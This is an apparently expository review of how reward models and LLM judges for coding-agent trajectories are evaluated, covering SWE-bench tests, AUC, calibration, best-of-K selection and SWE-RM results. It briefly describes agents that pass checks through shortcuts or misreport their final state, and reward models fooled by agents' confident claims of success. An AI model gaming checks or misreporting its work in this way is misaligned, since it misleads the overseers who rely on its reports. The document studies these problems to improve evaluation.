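# Measuring reward-model accuracy on agentic coding trajectories

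## Coding-agent trajectories, and what a score for them is checked against

A coding agent is a language model that works on a software project by using tools to open files, run commands and edit code. The software that connects the model to the project is called a scaffold. Many of these studies use OpenHands, an open-source scaffold that gives the model a command line and a file editor. A trajectory is the full record of one attempt at a task, including every message, command, file edit and tool output. The patch is the code change the agent submits at the end.

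Coding agents often make several attempts at the same task. Reward models and LLM judges automate the choice of which attempt to keep, or which ones to reward in training, by scoring each attempt or picking the better of two. To measure their accuracy, researchers compare their judgments with a more reliable assessment of the same attempts, which can come from a test suite, an expert reader, the developer who requested the work, or the project's later history.

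### One bug fix, from issue to verdict

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presents a small bug in SymPy, a Python library for symbolic algebra, as an example of a well-posed task. A user reported that the function `kernS`, which turns a string into a mathematical expression, crashed on the input `(2*x)/(x-1)`. The report, called an "issue" on the code-hosting site GitHub, contains a few lines of code that reproduce the crash and an error message showing that the function used the variable `kern` before assigning it a value.

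The agent receives that text and a copy of SymPy from before the fix. In a typical attempt, it searches the repository for `kernS`, runs the user's lines and gets the same crash. It reads the function, finds a path that never assigns `kern`, changes a line or two and runs the snippet again. It may also run the existing tests for that file. Then it writes a closing message saying the bug is fixed, and submits. The patch may be two lines long, but the trajectory is much longer. In *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, the successful trajectories that Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024) collected for training averaged about 19 turns and 19,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). *SWE-CRITIX* (Hu and Chong, 2026) cites a benchmark of larger jobs where trajectories run from 53 to 532 turns and average millions of tokens.

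The verdict comes from tests the agent can't access. The developer who originally fixed `kernS` also added a test that checks whether the function returns `2*x/(x-1)` for the string in the report. After the agent submits its patch, the benchmark software applies it to the old code, adds the developer's test and runs that test.

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built *SWE-bench*, a benchmark of 2,294 such tasks. They started from about 90,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) in 12 popular Python repositories, and kept those that the project had merged, that resolved an issue and that changed the test files. They then ran the tests before and after each human fix, and dropped those where no test went from failing to passing. Each task has two lists of tests. The FAIL_TO_PASS tests failed before the human fix and passed after it, so they check the reported problem. The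 PASS_TO_PASS tests passed both times, so they check that existing behavior still works. An attempt counts as resolved only if every test on both lists passes. A missing test or a patch that will not apply counts as a failure. The median task has one FAIL_TO_PASS test and 51 PASS_TO_PASS tests.

Much of the evidence on reward models comes from SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task subset of SWE-bench that OpenAI released in August 2024 after 93 developers helped screen the original tasks for vague issues and unfair tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that some of the remaining tests still reject correct patches. Terminal-Bench tests whole jobs at the command line, such as compiling code or configuring a system. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) describes the benchmark as 89 human-verified tasks,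 each with its own test suite.

### Why anyone needs a score when there are tests

The `kernS` test exists because a person had already fixed `kernS`. Nobody has written such a test for a bug that is still open, which is the kind developers give to agents. Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2026) add in *Dockerless* that many private, enterprise and legacy codebases have no thorough test suite, or no reproducible environment to run one in.

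Where tests exist, getting them to run can take a lot of labor and computation, because each repository needs its own installation with the right versions of its dependencies. Pan and colleagues spent roughly 200 hours of human work and 10,000 hours of processor time making 2,438 tasks from 11 repositories runnable, and the packaged environments take up 6 terabytes. They had extracted 64,689 candidate tasks from 358 repositories and released these tasks without runnable environments.

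Tests are also coarse. Jimenez and colleagues distinguish six outcomes for a patch that applies, but the benchmark counts a patch as unresolved whether it fixes the bug and breaks something else, fixes only half the bug, does nothing, or leaves the code worse than before. Passing attempts also differ. *AgentLens* (2026) points out that an agent can satisfy a check while taking brittle shortcuts, skipping validation that the task required, or misreporting the final state.

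This matters most in training. A common method rewards each attempt according to how far its score is above or below its group's average, so if every attempt in the group passes, or every one fails, the tests provide nothing to learn from. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) gives this as a reason to want a continuous score. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) takes a more cautious approach, separating passing attempts from failing ones and having the agent's own model compare pairs within each set. The resulting bonus is capped so that every passing attempt still receives a higher reward than every failing one.

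### Reward models

Developers of chat assistants already had a recipe for reward models. They show a person two answers to the same prompt, record which one the person prefers, and train a model to score that one higher. The usual loss function rests on a model of paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. For a prompt x, a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l, with r the score, it is

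loss = −log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

The σ term is the model's estimate of the probability that y_w wins the comparison. With equal scores the loss is 0.69. If the preferred answer leads by 2 the loss falls to 0.13, and if it trails by 2 the loss is 2.13, so training pushes the scores apart in the right direction. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores. Adding 100 to both leaves it unchanged, so a single score has no fixed meaning. Training teaches the model to rank answers to the same prompt, but it doesn't set a score at which an answer becomes good enough. The loss can also be applied to more than text. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) uses it on pairs of websites, giving the reward model each site's source code and a record of an interaction with the site.

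Research on coding agents commonly uses a different recipe, which suits labels that belong to single attempts instead of pairs. Pan and colleagues took 1,318 successful and 1,318 failed trajectories, with test results as the labels, and trained a language model to read a trajectory and answer YES or NO. To get a score they did not simply take the answer. They read off the log-probabilities that the model assigned to the two words, l_yes and l_no, and computed

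score = exp(l_yes) / (exp(l_yes) + exp(l_no)).

Suppose the model gives YES a probability of 0.72 and NO a probability of 0.18, with the remaining 0.10 spread over other words. The score is 0.72 / 0.90, or 0.80. This equals σ(l_yes − l_no), the same function as in the Bradley-Terry loss, but here it compares two answers about one attempt rather than two attempts. In principle, the score therefore has meaning on its own, because about 80% of all attempts that score 0.80 should succeed. Shum and colleagues use the same formula, and Zeng and colleagues use it with the digits 1 and 0 in place of YES and NO.

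This line of research effectively dates from the SWE-Gym paper of December 2024, although that paper cites a blog post from the same year by the company Nebius on training and search for software agents. In the SWE-Gym paper, Pan and colleagues sampled 16 attempts at each task in SWE-bench Verified and submitted the one with the highest reward-model score. The success rate rose from 20.6% with a single attempt to 32.0%. At least one of the 16 attempts succeeded on 42.8% of the tasks, so the reward model captured about half of the gain that perfect selection would have brought.

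*R2E-Gym* (Jain, Singh and colleagues, April 2025) followed with a larger set of training tasks and an alternative to the reward model, a second agent that writes new tests for each patch. When used to choose among 26 attempts, the reward model reached 42.8% and the generated tests reached 43.7%. Combining the two reached 51%, which suggests that they made different mistakes.

### LLM judges

An LLM judge needs a prompt but no training. In pointwise judging, the prompt contains one attempt, and the model returns a verdict or a number. For example, the prompt might include an issue and a patch and ask whether the patch resolves the issue. In pairwise judging, the prompt contains two attempts, and the model picks the better one. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* uses pairwise judging to predict which of two websites a person would prefer, and pointwise judging to label each requirement of a site as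 working, broken or unverifiable.

Hu and Chong cite earlier findings that language models judge better when they compare two candidates than when they assess one at a time. But comparing every pair among 16 attempts takes 120 comparisons, and the preferred attempt in a pair may still have failed. A developer with a single patch has nothing to compare it with. Hu and Chong use paired trajectories to produce explanations for training, but the model they train judges one trajectory at a time. It also writes out its reasoning before its verdict, as a prompted judge might, so the distinction between reward models and LLM judges is less clear than it was in 2024.

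### The patch alone, or the whole trajectory

Patch evaluators and trajectory evaluators also receive different inputs. For the `kernS` task, a patch evaluator would get the issue and a two-line change. A trajectory evaluator would also get the crash that the agent reproduced, the output of the rerun and any test results, all of which are evidence about whether the fix works. The trajectory would also include the agent's final claim of success, which is much weaker evidence.

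Jain and colleagues measured the difference by training versions of their reward model on different inputs.

| Input to the reward model | Accuracy | Success rate, best of 26 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Patch and trajectory | 71.82% | 42.8% |
| Agent's written thoughts removed | 68.77% | 41.4% |
| Patch only | 68.01% | 37.6% |

They conclude that the model relies heavily on the agent's thoughts. In one failed attempt that the model had marked as correct, it gave the most attention to the agent's own claims that the fix worked. The accuracy column fits that reading, but the selection column fits it less well, since performance there drops by 1.4 points without the thoughts and by 5.2 without the entire trajectory. Most of the trajectory's benefit for choosing among attempts seems to come from the commands and their output.

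Zeng and colleagues give their evaluator the repository instead of the agent's steps. The evaluator generates two to four questions, such as where the fix should take effect and what else could break, and sub-agents search the code for answers before it gives a score. This removes the need to run tests. However, the evaluator also takes the human-written reference patch as input, so the published design does not cover bugs that nobody has fixed yet.

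### Four reference labels

Accuracy, for any of these evaluators, means agreement with a reference label. Researchers have used four, and they observe different things.

Test results show how the patched program behaves on particular inputs. For `kernS`, those inputs are one string from the bug report and whatever SymPy's older tests cover. Tests are easy to repeat once the environment exists, and most studies of reward models rely on them. These studies therefore leave out tasks without runnable tests, where a reward model is most useful.

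Expert review records a skilled reader's judgement of the code, including whether it is correct and whether it belongs in the project. This judgement can differ greatly from the test result. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), from the evaluation organisation METR, estimates that project maintainers would reject roughly half of the agent patches that pass the tests. Reviewing whole trajectories is harder than reviewing patches. *AgentLens* reports that, in informal trials, its human annotators agreed with an LLM judge at least as often as with one another, and it describes the work as exhausting and error-prone. The trials were too informal to be conclusive, but they are a reason not to assume that a human label on a long trajectory is correct.

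Developers' preferences record which output a person chose while working. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) uses them to check LLM judges in autocompletion, code editing and programming by chat, all shorter exchanges than an agent's run through a repository. A preference can reflect convenience or style, which tests don't measure. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* that user ratings may rest on surface impressions or accidental clicks, or may come before a bug is found.

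A score can be checked against what the project later did with the code. Wang and colleagues use two such measures: whether the pull request was merged, and code survival, the fraction of the agent's lines that remain in the final merged change. Neither requires anyone to fill in a rating. But one pull request can include work from several conversations with an agent, and users can often repair the work before it is merged. If a SymPy maintainer replaced the agent's two lines with two better ones and merged the result, the agent's attempt would still be labelled "merged".

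## How accuracy is calculated, and why the measures disagree

A reward model's scores can look good on one measure of accuracy and bad on another, even when both measures use the same reference labels. In an invented example, an agent makes four attempts at each of two tasks. Test results supply the labels, and a reward model gives each attempt a score between 0 and 1.

| Task | Scores of successful attempts | Scores of failed attempts |
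|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 |

Task A is easy for this agent and task B is hard. The reward model's scores are high on task A and low on task B, but within each task the failures score above the successes.

### Verdicts on single attempts

A developer with one patch needs a yes or a no. A threshold turns scores into verdicts: with a threshold of 0.5, say, the reward model accepts every attempt that scores 0.5 or more and rejects the rest. Plain accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the labels:

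accuracy = (accepted successes + rejected failures) / all attempts.

In the example, the reward model accepts every trajectory from task A and rejects every trajectory from task B. Six of its eight verdicts are right, so its accuracy is 75%.

The 75% accuracy means little without knowing how many of the agent's attempts succeeded. An evaluator that calls every attempt successful is right about all the successes and wrong about all the failures, so its accuracy, called the always-pass baseline, equals the agent's success rate. The baseline is 50% here, so 75% is a real improvement. If the agent had succeeded on 75% of its attempts, an evaluator could have reached the same accuracy without reading any code.

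Precision and recall separate the two kinds of mistake. Each has a version for successes and a version for failures:

- success precision = accepted successes / all accepted attempts
- success recall = accepted successes / all successes
- failure precision = rejected failures / all rejected attempts
- failure recall = rejected failures / all failures

All four are 0.75 in the example. The false acceptance rate is 1 minus failure recall, or 0.25. The Youden index is success recall minus the false acceptance rate, so an evaluator that accepts everything gets zero. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) uses this index to compare judges across agents.

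Precision and recall for the success class alone can look good even when a reward model rejects almost nothing. On SWE-bench attempts, every reward model that Wang and colleagues compared had a success precision of 0.69 or 0.70 and a success recall of at least 0.98. Their F1 scores, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, were all 0.81 or 0.82. If 69% of the attempts succeeded, calling all of them successful would also give an F1 of 0.82. The models differed in how well they ranked attempts, but this difference barely showed in their F1 scores.

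### Ranking attempts and picking one

Pairwise accuracy needs no threshold. It pairs each success with each failure at the same task and measures how often the success has the higher score. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this measure for command-line tasks. In the example, tasks A and B each have three such pairs, and the success scores higher in none of them, so pairwise accuracy is zero.

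AUC, short for "area under the curve", makes the same comparison without requiring the two attempts to come from the same task. If s⁺ is the score of a randomly chosen success and s⁻ the score of a randomly chosen failure, then

AUC = P(s⁺ > s⁻) + ½ · P(s⁺ = s⁻).

An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The four successes and four failures in the example form 16 pairs. Three of the successes score 0.8 and three of the failures score 0.2, so the success scores higher in nine pairs. It scores lower in the other seven, which makes the AUC 9/16, or 0.56. The reward model in this example therefore has an AUC slightly better than chance, even though it gets every comparison within a task wrong.

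Best-of-K selection measures the result of using the scores. For each of N tasks, the software submits the highest-scoring of K attempts, and the measure is the success rate of what it submitted:

best-of-K = (1/N) · Σ y(top-scored attempt), where y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

Papers often write the best-of-K success rate as RM@K or Best@K. It is meaningful only when compared with the success rates of a random pick and a perfect pick. A random pick succeeds as often as the agent's average attempt. A perfect pick succeeds on every task where at least one of the K attempts did, a rate usually called pass@K. In the example, best-of-4 submits the failure scored 0.9 on task A and one of the failures scored 0.2 on task B, so it succeeds on neither. A random pick would succeed 75% of the time on task A and 25% on task B, or 50% overall, and a perfect pick would succeed on both.

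The random pick is a reference point more than a floor, since a misleading evaluator can do worse, as one of Wang and colleagues' reward models did despite an AUC of 0.59. The two reference points also allow comparisons between agents, by way of the share of the available gain that the evaluator captured:

share captured = (best-of-K − random pick) / (perfect pick − random pick).

Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Before the Rollout Ends*, tested one LLM-judge method on eight attempts per task from each of two agents. The attempts it picked scored 63.4% with the first agent and 69.4% with the second. Most of that difference came from the agents, because random picks scored 58.6% and 64.5%. The method improved on random picks by almost the same amount for both agents, 4.8 and 4.9 points. But the second agent left less room for improvement, so the method captured 35% of the available gain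 with that agent and 27% with the first.

Even pairwise accuracy within a task can disagree with selection accuracy, because selection depends only on which attempt scores highest. Suppose a task has four successes and four failures, and one failure scores highest while the other three score lowest. The successes score higher in 12 of the 16 comparisons, so pairwise accuracy is 75%, but the submitted attempt is a failure.

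### Easy tasks and good attempts

The 0.56 in the two-task example comes entirely from comparisons between tasks. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, split pooled AUC into its two sources. For a single agent,

pooled AUC = w · (AUC within tasks) + (1 − w) · (AUC across tasks),

where w is the fraction of success-failure pairs that come from the same task. In the example, 6 of the 16 pairs do, and the reward model wins none of them. Of the other ten it wins nine, because it has learned that task A is easier than task B. So the pooled AUC is 0.375 × 0 + 0.625 × 0.9 = 0.56. Pooled AUC rewards an evaluator for knowing which tasks are easy. Selection needs a ranking of attempts at one task, where that knowledge is useless.

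Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues report a real case in which one agent tried to fix two bugs in Django, a Python web framework, ten times each. It fixed one bug nine times and the other once. A predictor that gives every attempt its task's observed failure rate has a pooled AUC of 0.900 but an AUC of 0.500 within each task. Bulut (2026) shows in *It's the Problem, Not the Path* that any score that depends only on the problem has a within-task AUC of 0.500, because every pair of attempts at the same problem ties and ties earn half credit.

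On a benchmark with hundreds of tasks, comparisons within tasks barely affect the pooled figure. When every task has the same number of attempts, w is at most 1 divided by the number of tasks, or 0.2% for the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. In two collections of coding trajectories, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that more than 99.93% of the pairs compared attempts at different tasks. With only one attempt per task, w is zero, and AUC contains no information about how well the reward model ranks attempts at the same task.

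The gap between pooled and within-task AUC depends on the data. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues trained predictors on the opening turns of each attempt, using features such as message length and repeated actions. For one set of agents, the predictor that saw 20 turns had an AUC of 0.75 pooled and 0.65 within tasks. For another agent, pooled AUC stayed between 0.66 and 0.67 and within-task AUC stayed at about 0.50, however many of the first 20 turns the predictor saw. These results show that a predictor can have a respectable pooled AUC and still do no better than chance within tasks. They don't show that reward models are equally poor within tasks, because a reward model that reads a finished attempt has much more information, including the patch.

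Pooling several agents adds a similar problem. In *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026), a predictor that assigned every task the same difficulty still had an AUC of 0.715 because it used estimates of each agent's ability.

Pooling can also make an evaluator look worse than it is. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) gives a small classification example in which the scores have an AUC of 0.78 within classes but 0.60 when pooled. Scores for one class are generally higher, so its negative examples outscore the other class's positive ones. Pooling would similarly understate the accuracy of a reward model that ranks attempts well on every task but gives generally higher scores on one kind of task.

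Pooled AUC is still useful to a developer deciding whether to trust a single patch, because the difficulty of the task is relevant evidence. But it can mislead when it is used to represent performance on each task. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), an LLM judge of patches was more lenient on easy issues. Estimating the judge's error rates separately for each issue cut the error in forecasts of its effect on SWE-bench results from 5.35 to 2.74 points.

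### Tasks that don't count, and scores that tie

When all K attempts at a task succeed or all fail, the evaluator's choice cannot change the result. Such tasks contribute nothing to pairwise accuracy, and they shrink the differences between evaluators' best-of-K scores. Wang and colleagues therefore measure selection only on tasks with mixed results. With eight attempts per task, four from each of two models, 148 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified qualified.

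This makes differences between evaluators easier to see, but it also makes them look larger. A 10-point gain on 148 tasks is a 3-point gain on all 500. The set of qualifying tasks also changes with the number of attempts. If an agent solves a task with probability q, the chance that r attempts include both outcomes is

1 − q^r − (1 − q)^r.

If an agent solves a task 90% of the time, the chance that the task is "mixed", with at least one success and one failure, is 34% with four attempts and 97% with 32. A study with more attempts per task will therefore include more mixed tasks that the agent nearly always solves or nearly always fails, and picking an attempt at random will have a different success rate. Results on mixed tasks from two studies aren't comparable unless the agents and the number of attempts match.

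Ties cause a different problem, mainly for LLM judges that give whole-number ratings. Kwok and colleagues asked a judge 100 times to rate the same two attempts at a database task, one successful and one failed, on a scale from 1 to 5. The successful attempt scored higher 12 times, and the two tied the other 88 times. The judge's pairwise accuracy is 56% if a tie earns half credit, 12% if a tie counts as an error, and 100% if ties are excluded. Readers therefore need to know a paper's rule for ties to interpret its accuracy figure.

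The judge's probabilities contained more information than its ratings. When Kwok and colleagues replaced the most likely rating with the average of all five, weighted by the probability the judge gave each, the ties disappeared and the successful attempt scored higher 69 times. Over a larger sample of command-line attempts, whole-number ratings tied in 26.7% of comparisons. Averaging 16 ratings of each attempt reduced this to 5.5%.

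In selection, the ties that matter are those for first place. When a judge scored patches against a checklist written for each task, Yao and colleagues found such ties on 57% of tasks with one agent and 89% with another. The software must then break the tie by some other rule, and if it does so at random, much of the resulting success rate is luck. Continuous scores help but don't always prevent these ties. The final reward model from Shum and colleagues still produced them on about 18% of the same tasks.

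### Scores as probabilities

An evaluator is calibrated if its scores match observed success rates. Expected calibration error, or ECE, measures the departure from this. The calculation sorts attempts into M bins by score, usually ten bins of equal width, and compares each bin's average score with its success rate:

ECE = Σ (nₘ / n) · | success rate in bin m − average score in bin m |,

where nₘ is the number of attempts in bin m and n is the total. In the two-task example, the three attempts scored 0.8 all succeeded and the three scored 0.2 all failed, which gives a gap of 0.2 for each group. The success scored 0.1 and the failure scored 0.9 have gaps of 0.9. Weighting by the number of attempts gives an ECE of 0.375. With only two bins, divided at 0.5, the errors within each bin mostly cancel and the ECE of the same scores falls to 0.075. Two published values are comparable only if the bins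 were the same.

Good calibration doesn't imply good ranking within a task. Suppose the reward model gave 0.75 to every attempt at task A and 0.25 to every attempt at task B. Its ECE would be zero, and its pooled AUC would rise to 0.75. But all attempts at the same task would tie, so selecting among them by score would be no better than picking at random. Conversely, halving all the scores of a well-calibrated reward model makes it poorly calibrated but leaves every ranking unchanged.

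*Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) tested reward models on RewardBench 2, a benchmark of chat answers. The better-calibrated models also tended to be more accurate, with exceptions in both directions.

Selection also causes a problem for calibration, because picking the highest score favors attempts that the evaluator has overrated. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026) therefore also calculates ECE over only the selected attempts. In the two-task example, the selected attempts have scores of 0.9 and 0.2 and both fail, so the error rises from 0.375 over all attempts to 0.55 over the selected ones. The error over selected attempts is the relevant figure for a user who sees only the submitted patch and its score.

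### Two reward models with the same selection gain

Shum and colleagues found that these differences can greatly affect training. They compared two reward models, each trained on 20,000 coding trajectories and able to process very long ones. One learned from a mixture of agents and task collections, with two successes for every failure. The other learned from a single agent's attempts at a single collection, with four failures for every success.

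The mixed-data model raised the success rate on SWE-bench Verified by 4.7 points when used to select among attempts, and the single-source model raised it by 4.5. A researcher who measured only selection would have missed that the mixed-data model's AUC was 0.095 higher and its calibration error about a third as large. Shum and colleagues also plotted scores for 32 attempts at each of eight randomly chosen tasks. The mixed-data model gave high scores to successes and low scores to failures, while the single-source model's scores for the two groups overlapped.

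They then used each model as the reward in reinforcement learning. With the mixed-data model, the agent improved steadily. With the single-source model, training became unstable and eventually collapsed. They explain that selection uses only the highest score, while training uses the score of every attempt. A failed attempt with too high a score, but still in the middle of the ranking, doesn't change which attempt is selected, but in training it makes the agent more likely to repeat what it did in that attempt.

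A later set of runs measured the trained agents on other benchmarks. The figures are success rates in percent.

| Reward used in training | SWE-bench Live (Lite) | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench Mini | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and reward model together | 22.4 | 35.7 | 20.0 | 32.5 |
| Reward model only | 20.4 | 33.0 | 18.8 | 31.3 |
| Tests only | 20.0 | 33.3 | 18.5 | 30.0 |
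| Poorly calibrated reward model | 12.0 | 21.0 | 10.0 | 15.0 |

The agent trained with the poorly calibrated reward model scored far lower on every benchmark, with 15.0% on Terminal-Bench against 31.3% for the agent trained with the calibrated one. The poorly calibrated model is a third model that wasn't in the selection comparison, trained on only 5,000 trajectories. The calibrated one is the final SWE-RM, trained on about 100,000. Shum and colleagues describe the weaker model as comparable to the other in selection but lower in AUC and worse in calibration. The table has no row for the agent before reinforcement learning, so we can't tell whether the poorly calibrated reward made the agent worse or just failed to improve it.

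### What could have caused the collapse

A single counterexample is enough to show that reward models with equal selection gains are not always equally good for training, and this one is fairly convincing. The measured gains differ by only 0.2 points, or one task out of 500, but either could easily have been a point or two higher or lower on another sample of tasks. The true difference in selection could therefore be somewhat larger, although it would be surprising if that explained the collapse.

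This comparison can't show which property of the single-source model made training with it go worse. Its AUC and calibration were both worse, and its training data differed in the source of the tasks, the agents and the ratio of successes to failures. A cleaner test would stretch or compress one reward model's scores without changing their order. This would change calibration but not AUC or selection, so any difference in training would have to come from the spacing of the scores.

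There is also a reason to doubt that pooled AUC or overall calibration was the cause. The training method used by Shum and colleagues samples 16 attempts at each task and converts their rewards into

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

Adding 0.3 to every score on a task does not affect training that compares attempts within a group, because the group average rises by the same amount. Yao and colleagues prove this for offsets of any size and conclude that such training does not need scores to be calibrated across tasks. But these offsets do change ECE, and they change the comparisons between tasks, which make up at least 99.8% of a pooled AUC on SWE-bench Verified. Much of the measured gap between the two reward models could therefore be irrelevant to training.

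Shum and colleagues argue mathematically for calibration, using a simpler training rule that doesn't subtract the group average. They claim that a calibrated reward produces, on average, the same update as the true labels. This is not true in general. A reward model that scores every attempt at the agent's overall success rate is perfectly calibrated, but its average update is zero because every attempt gets the same score. The more likely cause is poor separation of successes from failures within a task, which pairwise accuracy would measure more directly than any of the three measures they used.

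*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that training can be arbitrarily slow even when the reward model ranks outputs perfectly, if it gives nearly the same reward to all the outputs the model being trained is likely to produce. Dividing scores by their group's standard deviation, as Shum and colleagues do, corrects for scores that are uniformly too close together, but not for scores that are unevenly spaced.

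High pairwise accuracy also doesn't seem to be strictly necessary. Yao and colleagues trained a small agent with rewards from an LLM judge that read only the first 40 steps of each attempt and scored them against criteria prepared in advance. The judge agreed with the test results on just 60.9% of pairs, counting ties as errors. Training still did not collapse, and the agent reached 51.6% on held-out tasks, compared with 49.7% after training on test results and about 44.5% before training. The advantage over test results is small, and the reported margins of error don't include variation between training runs.

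Yao and colleagues suggest that a reward with so many errors could work because each update averages over many groups of attempts, so errors in unrelated directions largely cancel. Repeated errors don't cancel, even with a larger batch. If a reward model consistently overrates attempts that end with a confident summary, every update pushes the agent toward writing such summaries. Two reward models can have the same AUC, ECE and best-of-K result even if one makes scattered mistakes and the other makes the same mistake every time.

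## Trained reward models compared with test results

Most studies of reward models for coding agents use the same design. Researchers run agents many times on tasks that have tests, then run the tests on each patch and label the attempt a success or a failure. They train a language model to predict the label from the trajectory. The model then scores attempts at tasks it did not train on, and researchers compare those scores with the test results.

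Pan and colleagues trained a reward model on a small set of trajectories in 2024. Of the 1,318 successful ones, 443 came from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 875 came from an agent they had fine-tuned themselves. They kept only trajectories of up to 32,000 tokens. The training tasks came from different repositories than the SWE-bench tasks, so the reward model could not do well in the evaluation by relying on what it had learned about a particular project. Jain and colleagues also kept the repositories separate and used the same length limit, but they trained on 5,700 trajectories, half of them successful.

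The best R2E-Gym reward model was 71.8% accurate. The agent in that study solved 34.4% of SWE-bench Verified tasks with a single attempt. If the attempts used to measure accuracy had a similar success rate, a baseline model that rejected every attempt would have been about 66% accurate.

Its selection results are also modest. At least one of the 26 attempts succeeded on 64.4% of tasks. Using the single-attempt success rate as the baseline for random selection, the reward model achieved 28% of the possible improvement. Adding generated tests raised this to 55%. The combined method keeps the attempts with the highest reward-model scores, ranks them by the number of generated tests they pass, and breaks ties with the reward model's score. Ties were common because on most tasks fewer than 20% of the generated tests distinguished the best correct patch from the best incorrect one.

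Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025) applied the same combination to a stronger agent, which solved 42.2% of tasks in a single attempt and 71.0% in at least one of 16 attempts. The combined method reached 59%, closing 58% of the gap between those two rates. Most of that gain came from the first eight attempts, which were enough to reach 57.9%. Together AI trained the DeepSWE reward model on correct and incorrect patches but published no accuracy or AUC for it. Later papers that used it as a baseline report those figures.

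### SWE-RM against two earlier reward models

Shum and colleagues trained SWE-RM on nearly 40 times as much data as the SWE-Gym reward model. They collected more than 400,000 trajectories from Qwen3-Coder-Flash, the larger Qwen3-Coder-Max and Claude Sonnet 4. These models used either the OpenHands or the SWE-agent scaffold to work on tasks from SWE-Gym, R2E-Gym, SWE-rebench and SWE-smith. Many attempts failed, stopped early or contained malformed tool calls, which left about 100,000 trajectories from roughly 170 repositories for training. The base model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, has 30 billion parameters but uses only 3 billion at a time. SWE-RM can read trajectories of up to 256,000 tokens.

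In the evaluation, three agents each attempted all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified 32 times, for 16,000 trajectories per agent. Two agents used the Qwen3-Coder models. The third used OpenHands-LM-32B, an open model that supplied none of SWE-RM's training data.

| Agent's model | Reward model | AUC | ECE | Best of 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands-LM-32B | SWE-Gym | 0.718 | 0.164 | 41.6% |
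| OpenHands-LM-32B | DeepSWE | 0.732 | 0.118 | 44.6% |
| OpenHands-LM-32B | SWE-RM | 0.748 | 0.080 | 48.8% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Flash | SWE-Gym | 0.776 | 0.223 | 51.2% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Flash | DeepSWE | 0.758 | 0.124 | 53.2% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Flash | SWE-RM | 0.783 | 0.051 | 62.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Max | SWE-Gym | 0.752 | 0.283 | 65.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Max | DeepSWE | 0.740 | 0.139 | 66.2% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Max | SWE-RM | 0.768 | 0.047 | 74.6% |

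A single attempt succeeds 51.6% of the time with Qwen3-Coder-Flash and 67.0% with Qwen3-Coder-Max, so SWE-RM added 10.4 and 7.6 points. The SWE-Gym reward model's picks did 0.4 points worse than a single attempt with Flash and 1.6 points worse with Max. The DeepSWE reward model gained 1.6 points with one and lost 0.8 with the other. Generating 32 attempts and choosing among them with either of the older reward models would have cost 32 times as much as a single attempt, for almost no benefit.

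### Nearly equal AUC, very different selection

AUC gives little indication of how well these reward models select attempts. On Qwen3-Coder-Flash, the SWE-Gym reward model and SWE-RM have similar AUCs, 0.776 and 0.783, but the attempts they select succeed 51.2% and 62.0% of the time, a difference of 54 tasks out of 500. The DeepSWE reward model has a lower AUC than the SWE-Gym model on the same attempts but selects better ones.

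This may be partly because the AUCs are pooled across tasks, so a model can raise its score by recognizing which tasks are easy. Shum and colleagues don't report pairwise accuracy within tasks, which would show whether the SWE-Gym model raised its AUC this way.

Selection is also much more sensitive than AUC to rare, extreme errors. Suppose a reward model ranks attempts at a task perfectly, except that it scores 2% of failures above every success. On a task with 16 successes and 16 failures, this lowers the expected AUC within the task by only 0.02. But there is a 28% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁶) that at least one of the 16 failures gets such a score, and the software then submits a failure. This chance grows with the number of attempts.

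Context length is another possible reason. The SWE-Gym reward model can read 32,000 tokens and the DeepSWE one 76,000. If a trajectory doesn't fit, the reward model can't score it, and a correct patch at the end of a long trajectory has no chance of selection. Shum and colleagues measured how much this matters by varying the limit on their own model:

| Longest readable trajectory (tokens) | Trajectories scored | Best of 32 attempts |
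|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 0.5% | 66.8% |
| 32,000 | 12.5% | 67.4% |
| 64,000 | 88.3% | 70.6% |
| 128,000 | 99.5% | 73.0% |
| 256,000 | 100% | 74.4% |

The model's 32,000-token limit meant it could score only four of the 32 attempts on average, so its "best of 32" was closer to a best of four. The selection figures suggest that these attempts came from Qwen3-Coder-Max. If so, the 32,000-token version scored only 0.4 points higher than a single attempt, and the SWE-Gym reward model's poor performance is unsurprising. The limit also makes the AUC comparison harder to interpret. Shum and colleagues calculate AUC over all 16,000 trajectories, but they don't explain how they handle trajectories that are too long for a reward model.

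But context length can't be the whole explanation. The DeepSWE reward model has a longer context than the 64,000-token version of SWE-RM, yet its selection result was lower, at 66.2% against 70.6%. In the last row of the table, going from 128,000 to 256,000 tokens let only another 0.5% of trajectories fit, yet selection rose by 1.4 points, or seven tasks. Some of that gain is probably due to chance or to training on longer examples.

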